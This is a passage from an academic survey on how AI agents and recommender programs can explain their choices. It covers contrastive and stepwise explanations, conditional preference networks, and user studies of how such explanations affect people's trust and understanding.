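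These two swaps involve different attributes, so a program can present them in either order. Belahcene and colleagues suggest starting with the strongest swap or the one closest to what the person has said. They expect the order to affect how persuasive the explanation is, but they did not test this.

### Steps that the listener may reject

When the person's statements don't support a complete chain of swaps, a program can include a step that she might not agree with. In Ouerdane's example, the explanation for hotels g and a is that the traveller prefers wifi to a low tax, and that she *might* prefer being close to the city to having breakfast. Each step in such a "questionable" explanation fits at least one value function compatible with her statements, but not necessarily every such function. *Questionable Stepwise Explanations for a Robust Additive Preference Model*, a 2024 paper by Amoussou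 and others, presents a way to compute these explanations and argues that they can explain more recommendations than necessary swaps can.

*Des explications transitives questionnables au service de l’élicitation de préférences additives* (Amoussou, Belahcene and colleagues, 2023) uses the uncertain swaps to learn about the person. The program looks for the shortest chain that contains at least one uncertain swap, and it may use the person's earlier comparisons as links. The person accepts or rejects each swap. The program adds her answers to what it knows, works out what now follows, and then explains another comparison.

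In their worked example, a person has to choose one of eight options with six yes-or-no attributes, a to f. Her first statements leave five options that could still be the best:

1. The program explains a preference that she had stated herself, suggesting that a matters more to her than d, and b more than f. She accepts both swaps, which rules out one option.
2. It explains a second preference with three swaps, and she accepts them all. Two options remain.
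3. It suggests that a matters more than b. She rejects this, but both options remain possible.
4. It suggests that c matters more than e, and e more than a. She accepts the first and rejects the second.

The two remaining options both have b and c, but one also has a and the other has e. In her last rejection, she denies that e matters more than a, which tells the program that the option with a is better.

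The method makes good use of disagreement, but it turns an explanation into a guess, which can give the wrong reason for a correct conclusion. In the first round, she knew which option she preferred, and the program was guessing why. In the fourth, the comparison the program was explaining followed from what she had already said, so that comparison remained true after she rejected a step in the explanation. A program that uses questionable steps should therefore make clear which ones it is unsure of, as the word "might" does in the hotel example.

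Amoussou and colleagues assume that the person judges every swap correctly and never takes back a statement. Real users may be less reliable. If a program presents a swap as a reason for a sound recommendation, some people will probably accept the swap without much thought, and the program would then treat it as a fact about their preferences. The example only illustrates the method, and the researchers say simulations are still needed to measure how much it helps.

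### Learning which explanations people prefer

A comparison often has several valid explanations, as the exam example does, and the designers of these programs usually pick the one with the fewest steps. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, AAAI 2026) instead tests a program that learns from users which explanations they like. The program explains puzzles such as Sudoku rather than choices between options. Each step uses the puzzle's rules and digits already in the grid to explain why a cell must contain a certain digit.

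A larger explanation can be clearer than a smaller one. Foschini and colleagues give an example in which two explanations justify the same digit, a 6. One uses four known digits and three rules, and the other uses eight known digits but only one rule. They consider the second easier to understand, although it has more parts.

Their program describes each explanation by features such as the number of digits and the number of rules of each kind. It gives each feature a weight and looks for the explanation with the lowest weighted sum. To learn the weights, it shows the user two explanations and asks which is better. After each answer, it updates the weights by

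new weights = old weights + η × (features of the rejected explanation − features of the chosen one),

where η controls the size of the change. If the rejected explanation used more rules, for example, rules become more costly. The program avoids pairs in which one explanation is at least as good as the other on every feature, because the answer would teach it little. It also favours pairs that differ on features that seem important or that it has rarely tested.

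In a study with Sudoku puzzles, researchers asked 30 people to choose between the smallest explanation of each step in a new 56-step puzzle and one selected using the learned weights. After 10 training questions, participants still favoured the smallest explanations, choosing them 52% of the time and the learned ones 25%. After 30 questions, they chose the learned explanations 71% of the time and the smallest ones 11%. (In the remaining cases, they had no preference.) Another 20 questions made little difference. With an older learning method, participants chose the learned explanations only 45% of the time after 30 questions.

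A similar program could learn whether people who compare options prefer fewer steps, fewer cons in each step or wider margins. It would have to find features that matter for such comparisons, since the rows and columns of a Sudoku have no equivalent there. Answering thirty questions may be reasonable for someone who uses a system every day, but few people would answer that many to understand a single choice of hotel. The study recorded which explanations people picked, and these may not be the ones they understood best.

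## Keeping the explanation short when many options were rejected

When a traveller books one of 50 hotels, a program that justifies the booking against each rejected hotel separately needs 49 comparisons. If it splits each comparison into two trade-offs, the traveller has to read 98 trade-offs. To explain its ranking of all the hotels, the program would have to cover all 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs.

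The numbers grow much faster if a program has to explain someone's preferences over every possible hotel. Ten yes-or-no features, such as wifi or a pool, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different hotels, which make 523,776 pairs of hotels.

Programs can keep their explanations short by covering only the rejected option that the listener asks about, by selecting or grouping the rejected options, or by stating a rule that implies the comparisons, but each of these methods leaves something out.

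### When the question names the foil

Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full explanation. In the coffee example, the full explanation of why the agent fetched its own staff card has six factors. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, only two remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred fetching it to borrowing one.

The filter depends on where the fact and the foil part in the goal-plan tree. Here they part at the goal of getting a staff card, since each is a way to get one. The filter removes:

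- Goals above both actions. The agent wanted kitchen coffee whichever card it used.
- Conditions of options above both actions. A staff card had to be available in either case.
- Failed conditions and valuings from choices higher up. Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee don't help to explain the choice between two cards.
- Preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation to argue that someone who asks about an action found nothing surprising before it.

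If the agent tries its options in a fixed order, the filter also leaves out the options that come before the foil. Suppose the agent tries the kitchen, then Ann's office, then the shop, and ends up at the shop. If someone asks why it didn't go to Ann's office, the explanation leaves out why the kitchen was closed.

Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones on his 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes. Once the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same, so the gap widened as full explanations got longer. This makes sense because the full explanation collects factors from every level above the action, while the contrastive one ignores the levels above the point where the fact and the foil diverge.

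However, the filter keeps the other rejected options at that point. Suppose an agent chooses among 50 available hotels in a single step, and someone asks why it booked the Grand instead of the Plaza. Winikoff's formula still generates a valuing for each of the 49 rejected hotels, although the listener asked about only one. His test could not show this problem because no choice in its random trees had more than five options. The filter therefore helps more with deep trees than with wide ones. A designer could remove the extra valuings by keeping only the one that compares the chosen branch with the foil's branch.

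### When the question leaves the foil unstated

If someone asks "why did you fetch your own card?" without naming an alternative, the program has to work out what they might have expected instead. Winikoff counts an action as a valid foil if the agent didn't do it but could have done it in place of the action being explained. To find valid foils, the program looks for a choice above both actions and checks that each is a possible first action on its own branch. The valid foils for fetching its own card are borrowing a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop.

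The program then generates a contrastive explanation for each valid foil and combines them, keeping any factor relevant to at least one foil. In the coffee example, this brings back all six factors. The shop foil alone brings back all six, because going to the shop and fetching the card branch apart at the top of the tree. The only goal they share is getting coffee, which the full explanation already left out.

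For the same reason, someone who explicitly asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop gets an answer with all six factors. These include Ann's absence and the agent's preference for its own card over a colleague's, neither of which explains why the agent didn't go to the shop.

The definition also causes trouble for actions that come later in a sequence. Going to the kitchen is the second step of getting kitchen coffee, so it isn't a possible first action on its branch. Taken literally, the definition gives it no valid foils, so the combined explanation is empty and the program would have to give the full explanation instead.

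A program could keep the answer short by guessing a single foil, but it might guess wrong. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The full explanation includes the fact that the first side was ready. If the foil is throwing the pancake, the contrastive explanation is only that the robot had a spatula. That answer doesn't help someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake then instead of waiting. Winikoff suggests letting users state the foil themselves.

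### One foil for each objective

People can name a foil only if they know what else the agent could have done, which is hard when a planner has chosen among thousands of routes. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) therefore has the program choose the foils.

In the example, a robot drives through a building and tries to minimize its travel time, the expected number of collisions, and its intrusiveness, which depends on whether it drives through public or private areas. The planner gives each objective a weight and picks the plan with the lowest weighted sum.

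To find a foil, the program searches for a plan that improves one objective by at least a set amount. It gives that objective a small weight, so the search mainly minimizes the others. It repeats this for each objective, so three objectives produce at most three foils, however many routes there are.

For each foil, the program fills in a template with what the alternative would improve, what it would make worse, and why the robot rejected it. For example, another route might be 5 minutes shorter but have 0.4 more expected collisions, and the explanation is that the time saved isn't worth the extra collisions. If no plan can improve an objective, the program reports that the robot's plan is the best on that objective.

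A few foils like these can reveal a lot about the robot's weights. If the two routes are equally intrusive and the robot rejects the shorter one, it treats 0.4 expected collisions as at least as bad as 5 minutes of travel, or one collision as at least as bad as 12.5 minutes. If it also rejects an equally intrusive route that has 0.2 fewer expected collisions but takes 4 minutes longer, it treats one collision as no worse than 20 minutes. A user who would accept a delay of only 5 minutes to avoid a collision can tell that the robot's priorities differ from hers.

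Designers have to decide how large an improvement the program should look for. If it is very small, the foil may be almost identical to the robot's plan, and comparing them teaches the user little. If it is too large, there may be no plan that achieves it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest treating the improvement as a target and penalizing plans that fall short. They leave open how to set the target and the penalty.

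The program may also leave out the foil the user had in mind. For example, it never shows a dominated route, but someone who doesn't know the building may have expected the robot to take one. She would then learn how the robot trades time against safety, but not what was wrong with the route she expected.

### The simplest reason for each rejected option

Another approach is to cover every rejected option but explain each one as simply as possible. In *Generating Explanations to Justify Choice*, a thesis chapter, Nunes describes a program that tries several kinds of reason and gives the first one that applies. The four most common are:

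- **Domination:** compared with the chosen option, the rejected one has cons but no pros.
- **A failed requirement:** the rejected option has a value that the user won't accept or dislikes, and the chosen option has nothing as bad.
- **Decisive criteria:** some of the rejected option's cons are enough to outweigh all its pros.
- **A trade-off:** the program has to mention both pros and cons.

In an example with six apartments, the program chooses apartment B and rejects the others for these reasons:

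- A: its zone and its distance from the university.
- C: its zone, which the user doesn't accept.
- D: its distance from the university.
- E: it has a better brand but is farther from the university.
- F: it has a better brand but a worse price and "cost-benefit relationship".

Each explanation is short, but the last one is misleading. The program adds up weighted pros and cons, but it also imitates people's tendencies to avoid extreme options and to favour options whose trade-offs look good next to the others on offer. Apartment F's pros outweighed its cons when the program compared it with B, so F would have won without these two adjustments. The user can't tell this from the phrase "cost-benefit relationship".

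Nunes tested the program on 113 sets of preferences that people had originally written in their own words. For each set, it chose among 144 options with 61 attributes. The third column below converts the shares into numbers of options:

| Reason | Share of rejected options | Average number out of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | 42.78% | 61 |
| Decisive criteria | 31.64% | 45 |
| Failed requirement | 13.03% | 19 |
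| Trade-off | 11.06% | 16 |

A program could cover all the dominated options in one sentence, but the user would not learn from it how any of them was worse, because Nunes's explanation for domination doesn't name an attribute. Some of these options may also have failed a requirement, and saying so would be more informative. Nunes's stated order puts failed requirements before domination, but the algorithm checks domination first.

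Even if the program grouped the dominated options and the ones that failed a requirement, about 61 others would still need their own explanations. Nunes's method simplifies each explanation, but a program using it for a long list still has to decide which rejections to mention.

### Grouping rejected options and linking them

*Justifying Dominating Options when Preferential Information is Incomplete* (Labreuche, Maudet and Ouerdane, 2012) varies the amount of detail in an explanation according to how clearly each option lost. The explanation shows why every option in a winning set beats every option outside it. One option beats another if the criteria that favour it have more than half of the total weight. The program has data on which groups of criteria the user considers more important than others, but not on the exact weights.

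In their example, option *a* beats six others, *b* to *g*, on four criteria. The user has said that criteria 1 and 3 together matter more than 2 and 4, that 2 and 3 matter more than 1, and that 4 matters more than 2 and 3. The explanation is:

- *a* is better than *e* and *f* on every criterion.
- *a* is better than *g* on a large majority of the criteria by weight.
- *a* is better than *b* on criteria 1 and 3, which the user has said outweigh 2 and 4.
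- *a* is better than *d* on criteria 1 and 4, and 4 alone outweighs 2 and 3.
- *a* is better than *c* on criteria 2, 3 and 4, and 2 and 3 are already enough to outweigh 1.

The program gives no details about *g* unless the user asks, because that result wasn't close. The designer decides how much of the weight counts as a large majority, here 70%.

The last line mentions criterion 2 because this gives the user a much easier proof. The line could be shorter without it, because criteria 3 and 4 outweigh 1 and 2 and are enough for *a* to beat *c*. But to prove that, she would have to add her first statement to twice her second and twice her third.

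The explanation leaves out how much better *a* is on any criterion, because the method uses only which option is better. If the winning set has several members, the explanation also doesn't show how to choose among them. A larger winning set can require more comparisons too. If 3 hotels out of 50 each have to beat the other 47, the program has to justify 141 results, so it depends heavily on grouping the easy results.

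Amoussou, Belahcene and colleagues (2023), in *Explication de recommandations issues d'un modèle additif*, arrange the comparisons in a tree with the chosen option at the top. Each option beats the ones directly below it, so the program doesn't have to compare the chosen option directly with every rejected one.

Their example uses the weights from Ouerdane's example with seven yes-or-no attributes. Each option is named after the attributes it satisfies. The best option, *bfg*, scores 204, against 188 for *cde*, 187 for *ad* and 166 for *ceg*.

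Each comparison needs a covering explanation made of simple trade-offs. The program can explain why *bfg* beats *cde*, because *b* outweighs *d* and *e* together, by 126 to 111, and *f* and *g* together outweigh *c*, by 78 to 77. But no such trade-offs explain directly why *bfg* beats *ad* or *ceg*. Both become easy to explain if they go below *cde*:

- *cde* beats *ad* because *c* and *e* together outweigh *a*, by 129 to 128.
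- *cde* beats *ceg* because *d* outweighs *g*, by 59 to 37.

(The figure by Amoussou and colleagues puts only *ad* below *cde*. It compares *ceg* directly with *bfg* to illustrate a comparison that has no simple explanation.)

Four trade-offs are therefore enough to explain all three rejections. But a tree of 50 options still has 49 links, so this method simplifies the comparisons without reducing their number. A listener who asks about *ad* also has to consider *cde*, which may not interest her. If she disputes that *c* and *e* outweigh *a*, which they do by only one point, the program's whole explanation for rejecting *ad* fails for her.

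### Stating a rule instead of comparing options

A program can state a rule that generates comparisons instead of listing them. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) introduced the conditional preference network, a compact way to write such rules. Each feature in the network has a table showing which value the person prefers, everything else being equal. The preference may depend on other features, and arrows in the network show which ones.

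In their example, a diner always prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. He prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These three statements rank all four dinners, from best to worst:

1. Fish soup and white wine
2. Fish soup and red wine
3. Vegetable soup and red wine
4. Vegetable soup and white wine

To prove that one dinner is better than another, the program changes one feature at a time, and each change must be an improvement. For example, it can get from the fourth dinner to the second by changing the wine to red, which is better with vegetable soup, and then changing the soup to fish.

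The ranking also puts soup ahead of wine, a priority the diner never stated. Because he prefers fish soup even when the wine is red, fish soup with the wrong wine ranks above vegetable soup with the right wine. If he only wanted the wine to match the soup, he may not have meant to give soup priority, and the rule would misdescribe his preferences.

Boutilier and colleagues then add a main course. The diner prefers meat to fish and doesn't want two fish courses, so he prefers fish soup with meat but vegetable soup with fish. The rule now has five statements, which settle 27 of the 28 pairs among the eight possible dinners. In the remaining pair, both dinners have vegetable soup, but one has a fish main course with red wine and the other has a meat main course with white wine. The fish dinner has the wrong main course, while the meat dinner has the wrong soup and wine, and the rule doesn't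 determine whether one important failing is worse than two lesser ones.

Other rules leave far more pairs undecided. Suppose a traveller has a separate preference for each of ten hotel features, and none depends on the others. Ten statements describe these preferences completely, but they only settle pairs in which one hotel is at least as good on every feature. These are 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, about 11%. The rule contains no trade-offs, so it can't determine whether a pool makes up for slow wifi.

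A rule is most useful when the chosen option is the best one possible. The program can then go through the features in order and give the preferred value of each. In the diner's case, it can explain that he prefers meat, fish soup with meat, and white wine with fish soup. These three reasons are enough to reject the other seven dinners. With ten yes-or-no features, ten reasons are enough to reject 1,023 alternatives, provided that no feature depends on itself through a loop of arrows.

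### Why a short rule can need a long proof

Often the ideal option isn't available, and the program has to compare two imperfect ones. The proof may then be longer than the number of differences suggests. Suppose the diner chooses between two set menus that both start with fish soup. One continues with fish and white wine, the other with meat and red wine. His rule favours the second menu, but the shortest proof has four steps:

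1. Starting from the first menu, replace the fish soup with vegetable soup, which he prefers with a fish main course.
2. Replace the white wine with red, which he prefers with vegetable soup.
3. Replace the fish main course with meat, which he always prefers.
4. Replace the vegetable soup with fish soup, which he prefers with meat.

The menus have the same soup and differ in only two features, but the proof changes the soup and then changes it back. A diner who asked why the program recommended the second menu might find this a strange answer.

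An artificial example shows how much longer a proof can get. We can write three yes-or-no features as three digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose someone's conditional preferences allow only these improvements:

000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

The first and last outcomes differ in a single feature, but the only proof that the last one is better has seven steps. This kind of sequence, called a Gray code, visits every outcome once and exists for any number of features. With ten features, the proof has 1,023 steps. The rule still takes at most two conditional statements per feature, if the conditions can include things like whether an even number of other features are present. People are unlikely to have such preferences, but the example shows that a compact rule can need a long explanation.

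It can also be hard to find out whether a proof exists at all. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, show that this problem is PSPACE-complete in general, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly not in a reasonable time. They prove this by relating the problem to planning. A conditional preference works like an action that an agent can take only in certain conditions, and a chain of improvements works like a plan.

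Their result covers networks in which features can depend on each other in a loop. Ordinary tastes can create such loops. In an example by Goldsmith and colleagues, a diner prefers meat if the wine is red and red wine if the dish is meat, but fish if the wine is white and white wine if the dish is fish. No network without a loop represents the same preferences. Ruling out loops makes comparing two outcomes easier in some cases, but *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that it is still NP-hard in general.

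Sorting options is much easier than proving that one is better than another. Boutilier and colleagues show that if a network has no loops, a program can quickly put any set of options in an order that doesn't contradict the person's preferences. A travel site could therefore list 50 hotels for a user without being able to prove that she prefers each one to the next. If the Plaza comes above the Grand, she may not have said anything that implies she prefers the Plaza. The site can only claim that her stated preferences don't imply that she prefers the Grand.

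## What people understood and trusted in user studies

After Jo explains why he went to the shop, Ann may like his explanation, trust his judgement more, or become better at predicting where he will go next time. One effect can occur without another, since she might like an explanation that teaches her nothing or trust Jo more because of a reason he made up. Researchers have measured all three effects in people who read about artificial agents or watched them act. The explanations people liked best didn't always help them most.

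### Which explanations people like

Winikoff and colleagues tested explanations of the coffee choice with 109 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three groups of participants read that the agent had got its coffee from different places. Everyone then ranked five explanations, worded to fit what the agent had done. For example:

- **Valuing and belief:** "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money."
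- **Abstract valuing:** "This is the best possible coffee available."
- **Concrete valuing:** "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop."
- **Beliefs:** "I've no money; Ann was in her room."
- **Goal and enabling belief:** "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her office."

Of the five explanations, the concrete valuing and the combination of valuing and belief did better than the other three. The abstract valuing came last in every group except the one whose agent went to the shop, where the coffee really was the best. That group and one other preferred the combination to the concrete valuing.

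The abstract valuing is close to a bare preference, so its low rank suggests that people want to know how the rejected options were worse. They also seem to want to know why an option was unavailable. In the example above, the combination does well even though it contains the same abstract valuing and mentions no other attribute. It adds only that the agent had no money, which explains why the agent didn't get the shop's better coffee.

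Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM. The user usually walks or cycles home, but SAM buys a bus ticket without asking, and the surprised user presses a "please explain" button. Participants ranked five explanations built from four kinds of reason:

- **Belief:** no bicycle was available, but money was.
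- **Valuing:** the bus was quicker than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
- **Desire:** SAM wanted to allow the user to catch the bus.
- **Link:** SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus.

Participants preferred the explanation that combined beliefs and valuings. The explanation with all four kinds of reason and the one with only valuings ranked next, about equally. The explanations with only beliefs and with beliefs and desires ranked last.

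From these rankings, Winikoff and Sidorenko estimated how each kind of reason affected the odds that people would prefer an explanation. A valuing multiplied the odds by about 11, a belief by 2.3 and a desire by 1.7. A link reduced them to about a third. However, only the longest explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link, and they don't recommend leaving links out yet. They conclude that explanations with a single reason, which several earlier researchers used, are too short.

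The user's expectations help explain the large effect of valuings. She expected to walk or cycle. The missing bicycle explains why she couldn't cycle, but only the valuing explains why SAM rejected walking. The valuing also includes the foil, the deciding attribute, and SAM's assumption about her priorities. The result therefore supports valuings that include a ground, and it doesn't show that people would have liked "I preferred the bus to walking" nearly as much.

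### Trust with and without an explanation

Winikoff later tested whether contrastive explanations make people trust an agent more. He collected 161 responses through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants. He excluded 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 who gave inconsistent answers about their trust, which left 104.

The participants formed three groups of about 35. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and the third read none. Each person considered three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios.

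None of the explanations contained a valuing. For example, the contrastive explanation for why the robot mixed the ingredients by hand was that it had no mixer. The study therefore tested the contrastive filter but not preference-based explanations, although the program also applies the filter to preferences.

These are the median trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Contrastive | None | Full |
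|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last column has two values because the paper gives medians of 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone in one place and reverses them in another. Either way, the contrastive group has the highest median and the full group the lowest.

People trusted the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042) significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. But trust with either kind did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation, so the study doesn't show whether contrastive explanations raised trust or full ones lowered it.

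Winikoff also asked participants whether the system had done what it should. In two pancake scenarios, people who read contrastive explanations were more likely to think so than people who read full ones (p = 0.005 and 0.040). In two other scenarios, people who read no explanation answered more positively than people who read the full one (p = 0.010 and 0.012).

On a separate question, people given contrastive explanations reported understanding the system better in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). This is weak evidence, because six independent tests would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if the kind of explanation made no difference.

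Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. When the robot took ingredients from the cupboard, its explanation had five parts, including that it had not collected the ingredients and that it wanted to make pancakes. He cites an earlier study in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. Kaptein and colleagues, who ran that study, suspected that the explanations told people things they already knew.

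Errors in the text may also have contributed. In two of the drone scenarios, the drone has agreed to deliver supplies to a first responder, but its full explanation mentions a task to guide the responder. A careful reader could have counted this mismatch against the drone.

More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. The robot and the drone acted sensibly in every scenario, so we can't tell whether contrastive explanations would also have helped people notice a bad choice. People who trusted technology more in general also tended to trust the particular system more, with correlations of 0.52 for the robot, 0.38 for the drone and 0.46 for SAM.

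### A foil that nobody had in mind

When participants compared contrastive and full explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios, the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. Winikoff suggests that people disliked a contrastive explanation if they had not considered its foil. In his example, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the foil was throwing the pancake.

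One of the drone scenarios also seems to fit this idea. The drone has agreed to guide a responder, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station. Most readers would probably wonder why it isn't guiding the responder. The contrastive explanation is instead that the drone flew towards the station rather than charging its battery because it wasn't at the station. It doesn't mention that the battery is low. This explanation names its foil, so readers didn't have to guess the contrast, but it was the wrong contrast for the question they were likely to have.

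People preferred the full explanation in the same two scenarios in which its readers were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. A designer who looked only at which explanation people preferred would have chosen the full one and missed this effect.

Winikoff didn't ask participants what they had expected the agents to do, so his suggestion remains a guess. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes an experiment in which some participants saw a contrast with the answer the program predicted they would give, while others saw a contrast with a random answer or one they had entered themselves. The researchers expected predicted foils to teach people more than random ones. They conclude that contrasts which anticipate people's mistakes can improve their decisions. This supports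 matching the foil to the listener, although the participants were learning to make decisions themselves rather than learning what an agent prefers.

How much a contrastive explanation helps can also depend on what people use it for. Winikoff cites a study by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars, in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve people's understanding but did help them judge who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

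### Feeling convinced by the choice of a phone

*Evaluating our Approach with a User Study*, another chapter of Nunes's thesis, describes a study that used the participants' own preferences. The 35 volunteers, almost all from two Brazilian cities, said what they wanted in a mobile phone. A program then chose one of 191 phones for each person and explained the choice.

Participants rated the choice of a phone for them on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after reading an explanation by Nunes's method. Their average confidence that the phone was the best one for them rose from 5.43 to 5.80 (p = 0.006), although only 26% of them would have picked it themselves. Their trust and their rating of the choice rose by less, and these changes were not statistically significant.

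They then compared three methods. Klein and Shortliffe's method lists the pros and cons that pass a threshold of importance. Nunes's method gives the simplest kind of reason that applies, and a method by Labreuche uses more elaborate patterns to relate the pros to the cons. The average ratings were:

| | Klein and Shortliffe | Nunes | Labreuche |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand why the program chose this | 6.20 | 6.17 | 5.50 |
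| The program made good choices | 6.33 | 6.17 | 6.00 |
| The program is trustworthy | 6.23 | 6.07 | 5.70 |
| This is the best choice for me | 5.80 | 5.73 | 5.40 |

Klein and Shortliffe's method did significantly better than Labreuche's on every question, and Nunes's did so on the first and last. Klein and Shortliffe's method and Nunes's did not differ significantly from each other. All of these results, including the row on understanding, are participants' own reports. The study didn't test whether participants could predict what the program would choose if their preferences changed.

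Participants reread some of Labreuche's explanations to make sense of them, and some complained that the explanations were complex and too long. But short explanations could be misleading. When the program explained that it had chosen a phone "because of its brand", many participants thought it had considered only the brand. Any explanation that cites only as many pros as it needs to justify the choice, such as a minimal sufficient explanation, could mislead people in the same way.

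People also objected to explanations based on domination, which say that the rejected option was worse in every respect. If someone had asked for 32 GB of memory, the program counted a phone with 64 GB as worse on memory. The resulting explanation was correct by the program's standard but seemed wrong to the participant. Another participant lowered her ratings when an explanation cited an attribute she had told the program she didn't care about.

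The ratings also depended on wording. Nunes's method and Klein and Shortliffe's sometimes cited the same attributes in different words, and participants still scored them differently. Nunes's method scored best relative to the others when it mentioned a phone's "cost-benefit relationship". As the apartment example showed, this phrase can hide the adjustments that decided the choice, so participants may have rated the explanation highly because it sounded reasonable.

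### Recognizing the wrong priorities

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people could tell if a robot's plan suited a particular user. They recruited 106 experienced Mechanical Turk workers and analysed answers from 99. Each participant received a price list for travel time, collisions and intrusiveness (for example, $1 per second of travel) and treated it as their own preferences. In each of three scenarios, the robot proposed a delivery route and the participant decided whether it was the best one available.

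The robot had planned with the participant's priorities in half of the scenarios and with different priorities in the other half. All participants saw the route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also saw one to three alternative routes and the robot's reasons for rejecting them.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. Sukkerd and colleagues also describe these participants as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. For a typical participant and question, their statistical model implies these chances of a correct answer:

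| Robot's priorities | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the user's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the user's | 44% | 75% |

Without an explanation, people did slightly worse than chance when the robot had the wrong priorities, and they were about as confident as when it had the right ones. Explanations increased confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The extra confidence was more justified than with the phones because accuracy also increased.

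Participants could use a calculator, so those with explanations could work out the price of each alternative route. If one was cheaper than the robot's route, the robot's route was not the best. They could judge the route this way without thinking about what the robot preferred. The experiment therefore shows that well-chosen foils help people check a plan, but it is less clear how much participants learned about the robot's priorities. Checking may be enough for someone who only has to accept or reject the plan.

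### Describing how a learned agent decides

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied an agent in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, it had to attack something in one of four parts of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. The 124 participants had never taken a course in AI. At every decision point, they predicted what the agent would attack and then saw what it did.

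One group saw no explanation. Another saw reward bars, which showed how much of each of six types of reward the agent expected from every possible attack. A third saw saliency maps, which highlighted the objects that most affected the agent's estimates, and a fourth saw both. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

In Anderson and colleagues' study, people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.005), but people who saw only one of the two did not. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than people who didn't see them (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

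People learned different things from reward bars and saliency maps. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent tried to maximize its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

Reward bars also helped a few people find a fault in the agent's estimates. These included large penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking an enemy, because they still reflected the random moves it made during SARSA training. After training, the agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option. Eight participants pointed out the fault. All of them had seen the bars, but they were only about one in eight of the people who had.

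These participants saw the bars for every type of reward and had up to eight minutes for most decision points. The results therefore support showing the whole comparison to people who have time to study it. A minimal sufficient explanation might have left out the strange penalties that revealed the fault.

The prediction results were less encouraging. The share of people who predicted correctly varied widely from one decision point to the next, and Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over time. However, gradual learning would have been hard to detect because the situations differed.

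### Showing what would have happened

Reward bars show what an agent expects to gain, but not how it would behave if it took the action it rejected. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) therefore introduces COViz, which shows the outcomes of both the chosen and rejected actions in a video. In the paper's experiments, a simulated car drives along a motorway while a second image of the car takes the agent's second-best action and then continues as the agent normally would.

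The researchers trained three cars with different priorities among changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants watched each car in four situations and then judged which of two things it cared about more. In the first experiment, each of 115 people saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw a different kind for each car. The average shares of correct answers were:

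| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the car without an explanation | 31% | not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both experiments, the combination did significantly better than either kind of explanation alone. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), another short paper by the same researchers, describes very similar experiments and reports the same advantage. The two papers may share data, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. In the second paper, participants could also answer that the car was indifferent. If participants in the first paper had the same three answers, guessing would be right about a third of the time, and people who saw only the clips did no better than guessing.

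Combining videos with reward bars helped most with a car whose two strongest preferences were hard to tell apart. A car may move right because it is rewarded for changing lanes or for being in the right-hand lane. A video alone fits both explanations, but reward bars show which type of reward the car expects.

The combination helped people, but in the second experiment 53% ranked it last, while 57% ranked the COViz videos first. One participant found the combination too confusing. People who saw it were about as satisfied as the others and no more confident in their answers. In the first experiment, people who saw only the clips gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, but the differences between groups were not significant.

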